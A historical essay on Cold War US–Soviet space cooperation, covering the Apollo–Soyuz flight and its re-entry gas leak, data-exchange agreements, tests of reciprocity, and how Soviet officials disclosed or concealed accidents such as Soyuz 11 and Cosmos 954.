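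Americans had to see Soviet sites to prepare for the flight, and Soviet officials worked to control what they saw. According to The Space Review, the officials created a control centre for the mission inside a secret rocket institute in Kaliningrad, near Moscow. Their orders called for isolating the institute's defence work, limiting the Americans' movements and preventing unofficial contact. Organisations listed the employees who could deal with Americans and took them off military projects while the joint work lasted.

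These precautions required the Soviets to lend scarce specialists to the project full time and build facilities that they could show to foreigners. But the separation also made it easier to let the Americans in. The Apollo crew saw the launch site and became the first foreign crew to inspect a Soviet spacecraft before its flight. Low travelled to the Soviet Union in May 1975 to inspect the hardware and lead the final readiness review with Kotelnikov. NASA reports that on 22 May, after the leaders of every working group had approved, the two men signed the agreement that both sides were ready.

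### The flight

Both spacecraft launched on 15 July 1975, Soyuz first and Apollo seven and a half hours later. Alexei Leonov and Valery Kubasov flew Soyuz, and Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Deke Slayton flew Apollo. After launch, Apollo collected the docking module from the top of its rocket's upper stage. The two craft docked on 17 July, and about three hours later Stafford and Leonov shook hands through the open hatch. The craft stayed together for 44 hours.

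On 19 July the two spacecraft separated and docked again, this time with the Soyuz mechanism as the active half. The two dockings showed that either mechanism could capture the other, which was the mission's main engineering purpose. Apollo did the steering both times, so the dockings did not show that a Soyuz crew could fly to rescue an Apollo.

The mission carried 28 scientific experiments, five of them joint. NASA had chosen its experiments from 146 proposals, after outside scientists were unenthusiastic about its own first list. Representative Olin Teague had asked for an American mission that would be worth flying even if the Soviets failed to arrive. NASA decided instead to rely on the Soviets arriving and to keep the experiments cheap.

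- **Artificial eclipse.** Apollo moved between Soyuz and the Sun and blocked its disc, so that the cosmonauts could photograph the corona, the Sun's faint outer atmosphere. This was a Soviet proposal, and the Soviet investigator reported detecting the corona.
- **Ultraviolet absorption.** Apollo shone beams of ultraviolet light at a reflector on Soyuz and measured how much returned. The results gave the amounts of oxygen and nitrogen atoms at a height of about 220 kilometres, and they agreed with the best earlier measurements.
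- **Microbial exchange.** Scientists took skin samples from both crews and found that microbes capable of causing disease had passed between them, but no other change of medical importance.
- **Zone-forming fungi.** Scientists compared fungi that had grown in orbit with others on the ground and found differences in their growth and spores. They had not yet identified the cause when NASA published its first results.
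- **Material melting.** The crews used an American furnace to process Soviet samples in weightlessness.

The microbial experiment came closest to safety-relevant science, because the two countries would need to know how infections spread between crews if they ever shared a space station. Neither side could have done it alone, since it required crews who had lived apart and then met. The ultraviolet and eclipse experiments needed two spacecraft, but one country could have supplied both.

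The one serious danger to the crew came on 24 July, five days after the craft parted. During Apollo's descent, the astronauts missed two switches that would have started the automatic landing sequence and shut off the small thrusters that steadied the capsule. The thrusters were still on when the astronauts released the first parachutes by hand at 5,650 metres, and thruster fumes entered the cabin with the outside air it always drew in at that stage.

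NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Mission Anomaly Report No. 1* (1975) found that toxic gas entered the cabin for 30 seconds, until the crew disabled the thrusters at 2,925 metres. The gas was mainly nitrogen tetroxide, which burns the lungs. Brand briefly lost consciousness, and Stafford put an oxygen mask on him. All three men went to hospital in Honolulu and recovered.

Senator Proxmire and other critics had worried about Soyuz, but the accident happened in the American craft. It came from a fault in Apollo's own procedures, at a stage when the Soviets had no part in the flight. The joint reviews concerned the dangers that each craft posed to the other. Partners whose systems meet only at a well-defined interface do not look for such faults on each other's side.

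### An expensive handshake?

The project cost the United States about $314 million, made up of $214.2 million that NASA charged to it and the value of the surplus Apollo spacecraft and Saturn rocket. The Soviet cost is unknown. In February 1972, NASA's leaders set a ceiling of $250 million, excluding the surplus hardware. A newer Apollo with a bay for scientific instruments would have raised the cost to between $267 million and $280 million, so they chose an older one without a bay and allowed $10 million for experiments, which they later raised to $16 million.

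Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology*, called the decision "foolish and feckless". He wrote that the money should have gone to another Skylab or some other project that made better use of the country's investment in Apollo. Newspapers made similar complaints, and one complained of a "costly space circus". The criticism is fair on scientific grounds, because the joint experiments were modest and another space station crew could have done much more. But NASA had considered flying its spare Skylab and dropped the idea in mid-1971, a year before the summit, because it would have taken money from the Shuttle. Without the joint flight, the surplus hardware would probably have gone to a museum.

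Critics had a stronger case about rescue, because the docking mechanism could not have helped a crew stranded in orbit in 1980. With Apollo retired, no American spacecraft could dock with a Soviet one for almost twenty years, and the Soviets went back to a probe and socket for their ordinary Soyuz flights. *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023) describes how NASA estimated the cost of a second joint flight in 1974 but did not fly it.

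Syromyatnikov's team in Moscow kept developing the docking design after the flight and produced a smaller version, APAS-89, with the guides pointing inward. The Soviets intended it for their shuttle, Buran, and in 1990 they launched a module with the new ports to their space station Mir. Buran flew only once, in 1988, without a crew, and never went to Mir. A Soyuz docked at one of the ports in January 1993.

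By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Washington and Moscow had agreed to fly the American Shuttle to Mir. NASA obtained docking gear from the Russian makers of APAS-89 and fitted it to the Shuttle Atlantis, which docked with Mir in June 1995. A later version, APAS-95, joined the Shuttle to the International Space Station until the Shuttle retired in 2011. It still connects the station's first Russian-built module to the American part, though the two halves of that version are no longer interchangeable.

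The new hardware would not have fitted the 1975 mechanism, but the idea of matching rings with three guides around an open tunnel survived, as did people who knew how to make it work. The idea of meshing rings came from Johnson's talks with Syromyatnikov, who was still developing it when the two countries needed it again, though the Soviets might have developed something similar for Buran without the Americans. This was a return on the money that nobody could have counted on in 1975, and it came about because the Soviets had kept the design in use for their own purposes.

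## Making sure both sides deliver

Apollo–Soyuz engineers needed the other side to deliver before they could finish their own work, but scientists who exchanged weather pictures or medical records did not. If one side of an exchange sent nothing, the other could only complain or stop sending too. In 1975 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the docking project was on schedule, while American and Soviet specialists in energy, computing and pollution had mostly held meetings about what to do. The GAO attributed the difference to the docking project's clear goals, a task that neither country could finish alone, regular communication and enough money.

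Most exchanges of safety-relevant science have no shared task of that kind. They depend on each side giving material of comparable value, on time and in usable form. The two countries first tried this in their space cooperation under the 1962 agreement, with poor results.

### What came of the 1962 agreement

| Project | What NASA expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather satellites | A full exchange of pictures in the second half of 1964 | Ordinary weather data from October 1964, and the first Soviet satellite data in August 1966 |
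| Magnetic field | Readings from both countries' satellites | Readings from observatories on the ground only |
| Echo II | Radio signals in both directions | 34 tests, in which the Soviet side only received |
| Space medicine (added in 1964) | A joint study in 1966 | Publication in 1975 and 1976 |

The weather project had the most detailed timetable. *Lt Col Trakowski's Conference with Dr. Dryden* (Worthman, 1963) records an account of the March 1963 Rome talks by a US Air Force officer on the American team. Pictures had to reach forecasters within six hours of being taken to be useful. The Americans wanted to exchange pictures of fronts, hurricanes, ocean air routes and regions with few weather stations. Soviet negotiators said they had nothing to exchange yet, but expected to fly a weather satellite late in 1963 and to have good photographs by the middle of 1964.

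The pictures were to travel between Moscow and Suitland, Maryland, on a cable that officials called the "cold line", to distinguish it from the emergency "hot line" of 1963. It opened in October 1964 but carried no Soviet satellite data for almost two years. According to The Press's *Russian Move Welcomed*, Soviet forecasters began sending data from the Kosmos 122 satellite in August 1966, which surprised and pleased weather officials in Washington. The line stayed open until 1984. *World Weather Watch and the Cold War* (Long, 2010) credits it with laying the groundwork for the system through which the world's weather services now share data.

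In the Echo II tests of February and March 1964, the radio observatory at Jodrell Bank in England bounced signals off the balloon to a station at Gorki University. The Soviets sent NASA recordings, along with photographs of the balloon inflating, but declined to transmit signals back. Hugh Dryden, NASA's negotiator, also wanted Soviet radar data on the inflation. He told the Senate that the Soviets "had not committed themselves" to provide it, and he did not fault them for this.

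### Unable or unwilling

A partner that fails to deliver may be unable or unwilling to do so. An outsider can start by asking whether the partner has what it failed to send. The Soviet Union probably had no weather satellite data to send at first. Its negotiators had warned of this in advance, and in a June 1964 letter to President Johnson, published by the National Security Archive, NASA called their technical explanation "quite plausible". The data began to arrive about two months after the launch of Kosmos 122, which The Press (1966) described as Russia's first serious attempt at forecasting by satellite.

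Kosmos 44, launched in August 1964 with no announced purpose, complicates this explanation. Specialists in Soviet spaceflight now identify it as an early test of the same kind of satellite. Either it and its successors returned usable pictures, which the Soviets withheld for two years, or they didn't, and the Soviets were hiding failures, as they often did.

The reason for poor quality is easier to work out. If a country sends blurred pictures because its equipment is bad, its own forecasters have only blurred pictures too. American meteorologists could compare a Soviet picture with an American satellite picture of the same clouds, then check whether Soviet forecasts were better than pictures like the Soviet one would allow.

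The other failures look more like unwillingness. The Soviet Union launched two satellites with magnetic instruments in 1964, and Soviet scientists published a catalogue of some of the readings in 1967. They could have sent those readings to NASA sooner. But NASA's own satellite for this work did not reach orbit until October 1965, so both sides were behind schedule.

The Soviets also had powerful transmitters. A team under Vladimir Kotelnikov had bounced radar signals off Venus in 1961, although its antenna was designed to follow planets and would have struggled with a balloon that crossed the sky in minutes. In June 1964 Anatoly Blagonravov told American diplomats in Geneva that the Soviet Union did not yet have a communications satellite, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The lack of a satellite does not explain much,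 because Dryden had just offered joint tests with American ones and the Soviets had put off discussing them. A partner that lacks equipment will usually accept an offer to use someone else's, so the Soviets probably had another reason, which may have been reluctance to reveal their ground stations.

The medical study needed no equipment. American and Soviet authors were to write separate articles on each subject, submit them by mid-1965 and publish in 1966. Soviet replies took up to two years, and the study came out nine years late, which is too long a delay to blame on editing.

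The Americans had limits too. Before the Rome talks, the Air Force reminded Dryden that the United States would not negotiate on inspecting launch stands, announcing launches in advance, or general agreements to exchange data and personnel. In 1965, Dryden summed up the work as "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation".

### The agreement of January 1971

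George Low of NASA and Mstislav Keldysh of the Soviet Academy of Sciences negotiated a new agreement in Moscow from 18 to 21 January 1971. The Soviet side wanted a general text, but NASA's negotiators pressed for goals as specific as possible because of their experience in the 1960s.

In 1971 the negotiators set up five joint working groups, for weather satellites, weather rockets, the natural environment, the exploration of space and the planets, and space biology and medicine. The 1962 projects had also had working groups, with a chairman from each country, but in 1965 Dryden had seen no sign of "a joint group working together". This time the negotiators added a list of tasks and deadlines.

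Under NASA's *U.S.-Soviet Agreement* (1971), each side had 60 days to confirm the text. Either could confirm some parts and hold back others, so a dispute over weather satellites, for example, would not delay the exchange of Moon soil. Once both had confirmed, each working group had 90 days to start work and a further fixed period to report to the heads of NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The environment group had to recommend what to measure and the format and schedule for sending the results.

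The Soviet delegation also included people who controlled the data. Yevgeny Fyodorov ran the Soviet weather service, and Oleg Gazenko directed the health ministry's institute for space medicine. In the 1960s, NASA had dealt mainly with Academy scientists.

By June 1974 NASA could list several results. Soviet scientists had briefed the team preparing the Viking landings about the latest Soviet flights to Mars. Ships and aircraft from the two countries had made coordinated microwave measurements in the Bering Sea. NASA wrote the list to persuade GAO's auditors to give the agreement more credit, so it left out the disappointments.

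The exchange of plans was disappointing. The two sides had agreed in 1971 to tell each other their scientific objectives, so that each could take the other's work into account. Seven years later Noel Hinners, NASA's head of space science, told Congress that this still needed to improve. According to *Soviet space cooperation on lunar planetary activities*, NASA was considering a radar mission to Venus in 1983 and knew that the Soviets were working on their own mission, but didn't know enough about its purpose. Soviet scientists found it much easier to discuss past flights than planned ones.

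### A few grams of the Moon

The 1971 agreement was most specific about the exchange of lunar soil. In September 1970, the Soviet robotic craft Luna 16 had drilled into a plain about 1,000 kilometres east of the Apollo 11 site and brought back 101 grams. The Soviet Academy of Sciences promised NASA about three grams from different depths of the core. NASA promised about three grams from Apollo 11 and three from the Apollo 12 core.

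The Soviets therefore received twice as much soil as they gave, but they gave up a far larger share of their supply. Their three grams were about 3 per cent of the Luna 16 sample, while NASA's six grams came from a stock of about 56 kilograms, or roughly one part in 9,000. The negotiators were right not to insist on equal weights, since each side wanted soil from places it had not reached.

Contact between scientists had helped prepare for the agreement. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the Apollo landings, describes how Aleksandr Vinogradov, the Academy's vice-president, presented the Luna 16 findings to some 400 scientists at a lunar conference in Houston a week before the Moscow talks. Later that year, he and Lee Scherer, who directed NASA's lunar exploration office, exchanged the samples (NASA, 2023).

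American laboratories could now test Soviet material themselves. The plain at the Luna 16 site is made of basalt, a volcanic rock, that is 3.4 billion years old, according to the Virtual Microscope's *21036 (15) LUNA 16*. Basalt from the Apollo 11 site is older and basalt from the Apollo 12 site is younger, so the third site helped show that lava flooded the Moon's plains over hundreds of millions of years.

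In February 1972 Luna 20 returned 55 grams from the highlands, which cover most of the Moon. Scientists had barely sampled them, according to Caltech, whose laboratory received a small portion and dated it. Soviet scientists gained soil from two more plains, which American laboratories had already studied in detail. They could check the accuracy of their own instruments by measuring the soil and comparing their results with the American ones.

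Exchanging lunar soil was a good place to start because it had little to do with safety. The soil was useless for building missiles, and a second laboratory would have exposed any false claim about a sample. The exchange gave both sides practice at keeping a promise that was easy to check.

### Medical data from long flights

Medical data mattered more to crews and were harder to check. By 1971 the longest American flight had lasted 14 days, and NASA was preparing to keep its first Skylab crew in orbit for 28. Soviet crews had flown for 18 days in 1970 and 23 in June 1971, so the Soviet Union had the only evidence of how a third or fourth week of weightlessness affected people.

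Under the 1971 agreement, each side would provide medical data from before and after its flights, along with the operational information doctors needed to understand the results. Measurements after a flight mean little without the earlier ones, because a weak heartbeat on landing may have been normal for that cosmonaut. The working group was to meet at least once a year, and it met more often than that. By early 1978 it was planning its ninth meeting (NASA, 1978).

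At the second meeting, in Houston in May 1972, the Americans described their medical rules for Apollo 16 and the precautions that kept its crew from catching infections before launch. The Soviets presented results from the 23-day flight, whose three cosmonauts had died on the way home when their cabin lost pressure. NASA's *Recommendations of the Second Meeting of the Joint US/USSR Working Group* (1972) records that these results included autopsy data.

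The two sides also agreed to work towards common medical examinations before and after flights (Friedman, 1972, *US-USSR space biology report*). If American doctors tested a crew's hearts hours after landing and Soviet doctors waited two days, nobody could tell whether a difference between the crews came from the flight or the delay. Using the same tests at the same times would let each country add data from the other's few crews to its own.

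It is hard to say how much this helped NASA plan Skylab. NASA's doctors had the Soviet results a year before the first Skylab crew launched in May 1973, and presumably considered them. The autopsy mattered most, because a longer American flight would have been reckless if weightlessness had killed the cosmonauts. But NASA had chosen the 28-day first stay in the 1960s, before the exchange began, and there is little direct evidence that the Soviet data changed the plan, though they probably made NASA more confident in it.

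Skylab then reversed the balance. Its last crew stayed in orbit for 84 days, a record that Soviet crews did not break until 1978, so for four years the United States had more to offer. After July 1975 no American flew in space for almost six years, and the Soviets had more to offer again. In late 1974 they had invited NASA to put biological experiments on Kosmos 782, an uncrewed satellite. *Soviet space cooperation in biosatellite programs* quotes a writer who called this a "cut-rate way" for the United States to keep learning. The exchange would have looked badly unbalanced to anyone who judged it only in 1972 or only in 1974.

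### How to judge what a partner sends

Neither government published a formal test of reciprocity, but these exchanges suggest four that a working group could apply.

1. **Did it arrive in time to be used?** The deadline depends on the subject. A cloud picture is useful for about six hours, while a medical finding has to arrive before the next crew leaves. Moon soil can wait for years. Judging everything by the calendar would make the lunar exchange look slower than it was and the weather exchange look better.
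2. **Can the other side's specialists use it?** They need to know how the instruments worked and what the units and formats mean. The receiver has duties here too. GAO found that American specialists in marine pollution had left Soviet technical material unread because they had no money to translate it, at a time when translation cost about $10 a page.
3. **Is anything missing?** A working group should agree beforehand what a full set contains, as the doctors did when they asked for measurements from before each flight. It should look especially for failures, since a partner is most tempted to leave them out, and they are often what matters for safety.
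4. **Can the receiver check it?** Lunar soil passes easily. With the medical study of 1964, NASA planned to compare what the Soviets reported with what it already knew from other sources, and saw this as a reason to take part. Specialists can also measure the same thing side by side. American teams did so in the Soviet Union in the 1970s, when their work seemed to confirm a Soviet method of predicting earthquakes. Later American studies did not bear the method out, which an exchange of reports alone might never have revealed.

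### Should anyone keep score over safety?

Withholding safety information until the other side delivers its share can defeat the purpose of sharing it. If NASA knew of a fault that could kill a cosmonaut, withholding it because Moscow's weather maps were late would endanger the cosmonaut without speeding up the maps. A country usually loses little by giving a warning and may benefit directly, as Washington hoped to with its 1962 speech on weapon locks.

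In 1964, Soviet negotiators proposed that each country do its own research, towards common goals, on closed life-support systems, which recycle a crew's air and water. NASA considered these systems critical for long flights, but Dryden's team decided to see first how the Soviets performed on the medical study. That study took until 1975, so it was a poor test, and the wait delayed work that could have protected crews on both sides.

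Accounting is useful, though. In 1964 the Soviets tried to avoid paying half the cost of the cold line, but gave up when the Americans insisted. An agency that cannot show Congress what it received will struggle to keep its budget for the exchange. Checking the data matters even when it is a gift, because a crew that trusts a wrong radiation reading may be worse off than one with no reading.

Exact accounting of each side's contribution may also be impossible. GAO complained that the United States was paying $49.9 million for the Apollo–Soyuz docking module while the Soviets offered a backup Soyuz that they could fly later for their own purposes. NASA replied that the Soviets were also paying to modify their spacecraft and fly test missions. GAO and NASA could not settle the matter without Soviet cost figures.

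Rivals should treat warnings and research differently. A side that learns of an immediate danger to the other's people should say so at once and expect nothing in return. Joint research, equipment and methods cost more and can pass on capability, so each side can reasonably release them in stages as the other delivers. Even then, the two sides should judge the balance over several years and several subjects. According to GAO, the 1972 US–Soviet science and technology agreement likewise called for an overall balance without "a rigid demand for perfect reciprocity" in each project.

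The main risk is that a partner that receives warnings unconditionally will see no reason to send any. The medical group's experience is mildly encouraging. At Houston in 1972, the Soviets shared the autopsy findings on three of their cosmonauts, even though NASA had nothing comparable to give in return.

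## Telling a rival about accidents and dangers

The joint working groups exchanged data that both sides had agreed to produce. Accidents, however, are unplanned, and a government that suffers one often wants to hide it, even when another country's crews face the same danger. In each case below, Soviet officials knew something that might have protected people elsewhere.

| Case | What the Americans first learned from Moscow | How long it took | What prompted it |
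|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber fire that killed Valentin Bondarenko, March 1961 | That it had happened | 25 years | Western research and a freer Soviet press |
| Luna 15, an uncrewed Moon probe, July 1969 | Its planned orbit | About a day after the request | An astronaut's telephone call |
| Deaths of the Soyuz 11 crew, June 1971 | The cabin had lost pressure | 12 days | Deaths the whole world knew about |
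| Soyuz launch failure, April 1975 | An older type of rocket had failed | Within three days | A joint flight due in July |
| Fall of Cosmos 954, January 1978 | Its reactor could not explode | Two days after the request | A question from the White House |

### A fire in 1961 and a fire in 1967

On 23 March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old cosmonaut trainee, was finishing ten days alone in a pressure chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. He took off his medical sensors, wiped his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw the wool away without looking. It landed on an electric hot plate, and fire filled the chamber. The doctor on duty took several minutes to release the pressure holding the hatch shut before he could open it. Bondarenko died of his burns hours later.

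*Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) traces how the story came out. A cosmonaut's 1977 book described a "young Valentin" without hinting that he was dead. Two Soviet émigrés published accounts of the fire in 1982 and 1984, and one was a surgeon who had tried to treat the dying man. In April 1986 the journalist Yaroslav Golovanov gave Bondarenko's name and the date of the fire in the newspaper *Izvestia*.

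By then the United States had had its own disaster. On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died during a launch rehearsal when fire broke out in their sealed Apollo capsule, which was filled with pure oxygen. Oberg points out that both cabins contained materials that burn fiercely in oxygen, and that neither had a quick-opening hatch or effective firefighting equipment. He argues that just knowing a cosmonaut had died in such a fire might have prevented the Apollo fire.

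But NASA had already had plenty of warning. In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles counts at least seven earlier oxygen-related fires in American test facilities, three of them in uncrewed tests of Apollo's own life-support equipment. The board that investigated the Apollo fire for NASA described another, at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas in September 1962. Two men had spent 14 days in a simulated space cabin full of pure oxygen when one saw a glow behind an instrument panel. He fought the fire until the smoke overcame him, and the other man collapsed before he could reach an oxygen mask. Both survived. In February 1965, a fire in a Navy pressure chamber in Washington killed two divers.

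Specialists had also written about the danger. In a 1964 survey for NASA, Emmanuel Roth warned that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in Apollo's cabin, according to Apollo Explorer's edition of *Moonport*, NASA's history of the Apollo launch site. That year Frank Hendel, a scientist at the company building the capsule, wrote that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad".

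The Senate space committee found that nobody had acted because NASA believed it had removed every source of ignition, and so thought a fire impossible. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), which reprints the committee's findings, years of successful tests in pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

The Air Force was also slow to learn. Four days after the Apollo fire, two men died in a flash fire in the same chamber at Brooks that had burned in 1962. Its air system still used the same absorbent chemicals in aluminium ducts, and investigators found that the chemicals and aluminium could react with water to make hydrogen. Charles adds that NASA was slow to learn from even well-known Soviet mistakes. Western engineers had looked down on the two Voskhod flights of 1964 and 1965 because the crews had no way to escape a failing rocket, yet NASA later flew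 Space Shuttle crews who had no way to escape either.

Charles concludes that news of Bondarenko's death would have made no difference. He is probably right, although the timing gives Oberg's argument some weight. NASA chose pure oxygen for Apollo in 1962, after what Charles calls a vigorous debate, so a Soviet warning in the spring of 1961 would have arrived while engineers were still arguing. The warning would also have drawn attention to the hatch. Apollo's inner hatch opened inwards, so rising pressure in a fire held it shut, just as pressure had held Bondarenko's hatch shut.

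Soviet secrecy probably did more harm in the case of spacewalks. Alexei Leonov struggled to move and hold on outside Voskhod 2 in March 1965 and nearly died, but he and Soviet officials told the world that the spacewalk had been easy. In June 1966 the American astronaut Eugene Cernan got into serious difficulty outside Gemini 9. NASA's own first spacewalk, which went smoothly in 1965, had also misled it, but this time the Soviets knew of a danger that the Americans had not yet met.

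### A telephone call in July 1969

On 13 July 1969, three days before Apollo 11 launched, the Soviet Union sent the uncrewed craft Luna 15 to the Moon without explaining its purpose. The mission was a last attempt to win something from the Moon race. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Luna 15*, the craft was meant to land, collect rocks and bring them back to Earth.

American flight controllers worried that radio signals from the Soviet probe Luna 15 would disrupt Apollo 11's communications, and the two craft would be orbiting the Moon at the same time. Christopher Kraft, then director of flight operations in Houston, turned to Apollo 8 commander Frank Borman, who had just toured the Soviet Union. According to Discover's *Luna 15 Accompanied Apollo 11 to the Moon*, Borman telephoned Mstislav Keldysh's office at the Soviet Academy of Sciences at 2 a.m. Moscow time. Keldysh called back early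 the next morning and told him through a translator that the information was on its way. Within hours, identical telegrams reached Borman's home and the White House with details of Luna 15, including its intended orbit, which posed no threat to Apollo 11.

According to Astronomy's *July 13, 1969* (2025), the telegrams contained nothing about the mission's purpose. Luna 15 crashed into the Moon on 21 July, about two hours before the Americans left the surface.

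Keldysh gave up very little. Jodrell Bank was already tracking Luna 15, so Moscow could not have kept its orbit secret for long. The useful part of his answer was where the craft would go next, which trackers could not tell. Even that soon went out of date, because Luna 15 changed its orbit more than once before trying to land. The chance of a collision was tiny, and the telegrams mainly relieved the flight controllers of one worry when they had many others.

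The Academy usually took months to answer an American proposal, so the speed of this reply is striking. Borman's question was narrow, he knew whom to call, and a Soviet refusal would have looked terrible if anything had gone wrong on such a closely watched flight.

### What killed the crew of Soyuz 11

Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev had spent 23 days in space, longer than anyone before them, when their capsule landed on 30 June 1971. The capsule came down normally under its parachute, but the recovery team found all three dead in their seats.

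American specialists disagreed about the cause. Some suspected the long period of weightlessness, because astronauts' hearts had shown signs of weakening in space and a monkey had died in 1969 after nine days in an American satellite. Charles Berry, the astronauts' doctor, thought a toxic substance might have leaked into the cabin. Robert Gilruth, the director of NASA's Houston centre, and Walton Jones, a medical official, thought the cabin had lost its air. The crew had no pressure suits, and there was no sign of a struggle.

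NASA needed to know whether weightlessness or a failed part had killed the men. If it was weightlessness, NASA would have to reconsider the long stays it planned for Skylab. If a part had failed, NASA had to find out whether Apollo had a similar one, and Apollo 15 was due to launch on 26 July.

Soviet officials at first gave no cause for the deaths. Time's *Triumph and Tragedy of Soyuz 11* noted that they had put the bodies on public display a day after the accident, and inferred that they already knew how the men had died but wanted to be certain before announcing it. On 12 July a Soviet commission announced that cabin pressure had dropped rapidly 30 minutes before landing because the craft had lost its seal. The commission had found no structural failure and was still investigating why the seal had failed. Its announcement largely settled the Skylab question ten months before Soviet doctors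 shared the autopsy data.

Gilruth asked about Apollo directly in a letter to Boris Petrov, who had led a Soviet delegation to Houston only weeks before. Petrov replied in mid-July that one element of the descent vehicle had failed, and that because this was a "specific and particular defect", it could not be related to Apollo. According to *The Partnership*, the accident did not affect NASA's plans to launch Apollo 15.

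Petrov's answer came in time, but NASA could not check it. He did not name the part that failed or explain how it failed, and he was vouching for an American spacecraft that he knew only from outside. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* explains that the cause was a valve. When the crew fired explosive bolts to separate the capsule from the rest of the craft, the shock knocked the valve open about 100 miles up. Patsayev tried to close it by hand, but the air escaped too quickly. Apollo also had a valve that opened to the outside air during descent, and fumes entered the cabin through it in 1975. An American engineer who knew what had happened on Soyuz 11 could have checked whether a shock might open Apollo's valve too early, but Petrov's letter gave no reason to do so.

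During the Apollo–Soyuz project, Soviet engineers told their American colleagues about the leak, but according to Oberg, the Soviet media had still not published the basic facts by 1988. Nikita Khrushchev had told nobody about Bondarenko's death when he was in power, but after the leak, in forced retirement, he said that the cause should be announced and that the United States should be told, since Americans were exploring space too.

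The Soviets halted crewed flights, redesigned the spacecraft and put later crews in pressure suits. NASA considered stricter suit rules for the remaining Moon flights but decided its existing precautions were enough. Shuttle crews then flew without pressure suits from late 1982 until the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. Charles counts this as another public Soviet lesson that NASA did not apply to its own rules for 15 years.

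### A failed launch before the joint flight

On 5 April 1975, 101 days before the launch of Apollo–Soyuz, Vasily Lazarev and Oleg Makarov were on their way to a space station when two stages of their rocket failed to separate properly. Their capsule broke away, fell back to Earth and bounced down a mountainside near the Chinese border. Both men survived, though the descent pressed them into their seats with about 20 times their normal weight.

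Soviet officials formally notified the Americans within three days, according to NASA. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, also discussed the failure with his American counterpart, Glynn Lunney, in one of their regular telephone calls. According to an American document held by the Ford Library, Bushuyev said that the rocket was an earlier version than the one for the joint flight and that the analysis was not yet complete.

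A full explanation came only in May, when Bushuyev gave Lunney and another NASA manager, Robert Aller, a detailed briefing at a meeting in Moscow. NASA reviewed the Soviet data and concluded that the failure would not affect the joint flight. Its administrator, James Fletcher, sent a summary to Senator William Proxmire, the flight's main critic. Soviet engineers told Americans privately that someone had wired the explosive bolts between the stages incorrectly.

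The May briefing was more useful than the first call. Knowing that the rocket was an old model could reassure NASA only if the old design had caused the fault. Someone could make a wiring mistake on a new rocket too, so NASA needed to know how the error had occurred and how the Soviets would catch it next time. Bushuyev was still right to call before he had all the details, because Lunney could then ask for the rest.

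The two men had set up their telephone calls for ordinary engineering, but the calls also served as an incident channel, an agreed line for warning the other government of a dangerous event. They had already used them in August 1974, when Soyuz 15 failed to dock. Unlike Borman in 1969, neither man had to find the right person, get permission to make contact or explain why he was calling.

The Soviet public did not get the details until January 1983, when Lazarev told his story in the army newspaper, almost eight years after American engineers had heard it. Moscow could trust NASA with an embarrassing fact because NASA needed it for the flight and had good reason not to damage a project in which both governments had invested so much.

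### A reactor falls on Canada

Cosmos 954 was a naval spy satellite that watched ships by radar and was powered by a small nuclear reactor. When such a satellite finished its mission, the Soviets normally fired the reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for centuries. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Cosmos 954*, they did this with Cosmos 952, its twin, on 26 December 1977. A few days later they radioed the same command to Cosmos 954, but it had no effect.

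American trackers noticed in early December 1977 that Cosmos 954 was losing height. On 6 January 1978 it began to tumble, and according to the CIA's *Cosmos 954* (1978), it was then apparent that the Soviets could no longer raise the reactor to a higher orbit. American analysts did not know why, and the Soviet government had not warned anyone.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, called in the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to express concern about radioactive debris, and Dobrynin brought a reply two days later. By most accounts, Washington wanted to know whether the reactor could explode and whether radioactive pieces might reach the ground. Moscow answered that an explosion was impossible and that the reactor should burn up in the atmosphere, although some pieces might land and cause minor local contamination. Soviet officials disclosed much less about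 the reactor's design and fuel, though a search team would have needed those details to know what to look for. The US Navy could also have used them to learn something about the satellites that were tracking its ships.

In its *Weapons Intelligence Daily Review* of 17 January 1978, the CIA expected the satellite to come down on or about 23 January. It fell on 24 January, scattering debris over Canada's remote Northwest Territories. By early March searchers had found at least ten pieces, one of them highly radioactive, despite the Soviet assurance that the reactor should burn up.

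Washington had quietly told several allies that the satellite was coming down but had not told the public. Brzezinski afterwards called the incident "a space age difficulty", but Time's *Cosmos 954* reported that one more pass would have brought the satellite down near New York. The best defence of American silence is that nobody could say until the last few hours where the satellite would fall, so a public warning would have frightened people everywhere without telling them where to go. The CIA's *Reaction to the Cosmos 954 Accident* (1978) records that Canadian officials praised American conduct and objected to Soviet conduct. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, an influential West German newspaper, called Washington's information policy "strange" and accused Brzezinski of playing down the danger.

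Canada had a legal claim because the 1972 Liability Convention requires a country to pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was careless. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up. In January 1979 it claimed about 6 million and complained that Moscow had given no warning and had not answered its questions fully or promptly. In April 1981 Canada accepted 3 million, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability in the settlement.

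The Convention had set rules for compensation but not for warning other countries. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted nonbinding principles asking countries to give notice when a malfunctioning spacecraft might bring radioactive material back to Earth. By then the Soviets had changed their satellites so that the reactor's fuel would separate and burn up more completely if a satellite fell.

### What moved officials to speak

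Asking directly was the simplest way to get information from a rival, and it worked in 1969, 1971 and 1978, though the answer usually covered little beyond the question. Borman asked about an orbit and was told what it was. Gilruth asked whether Apollo was in danger and was told no, but not why. Anyone who asks a rival about an accident should therefore ask which part failed, how it failed, and how the investigators know. Without those details, an assurance depends on the rival's understanding of a machine it didn't build.

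The Soviets did not always share information when the Americans asked for it. In 1985 the cosmonaut Vladimir Vasyutin developed a dangerous infection in orbit, and the Soviets refused to give American doctors the diagnosis. The two countries were not preparing a joint flight and their space agreement had lapsed, so Moscow lost nothing by refusing.

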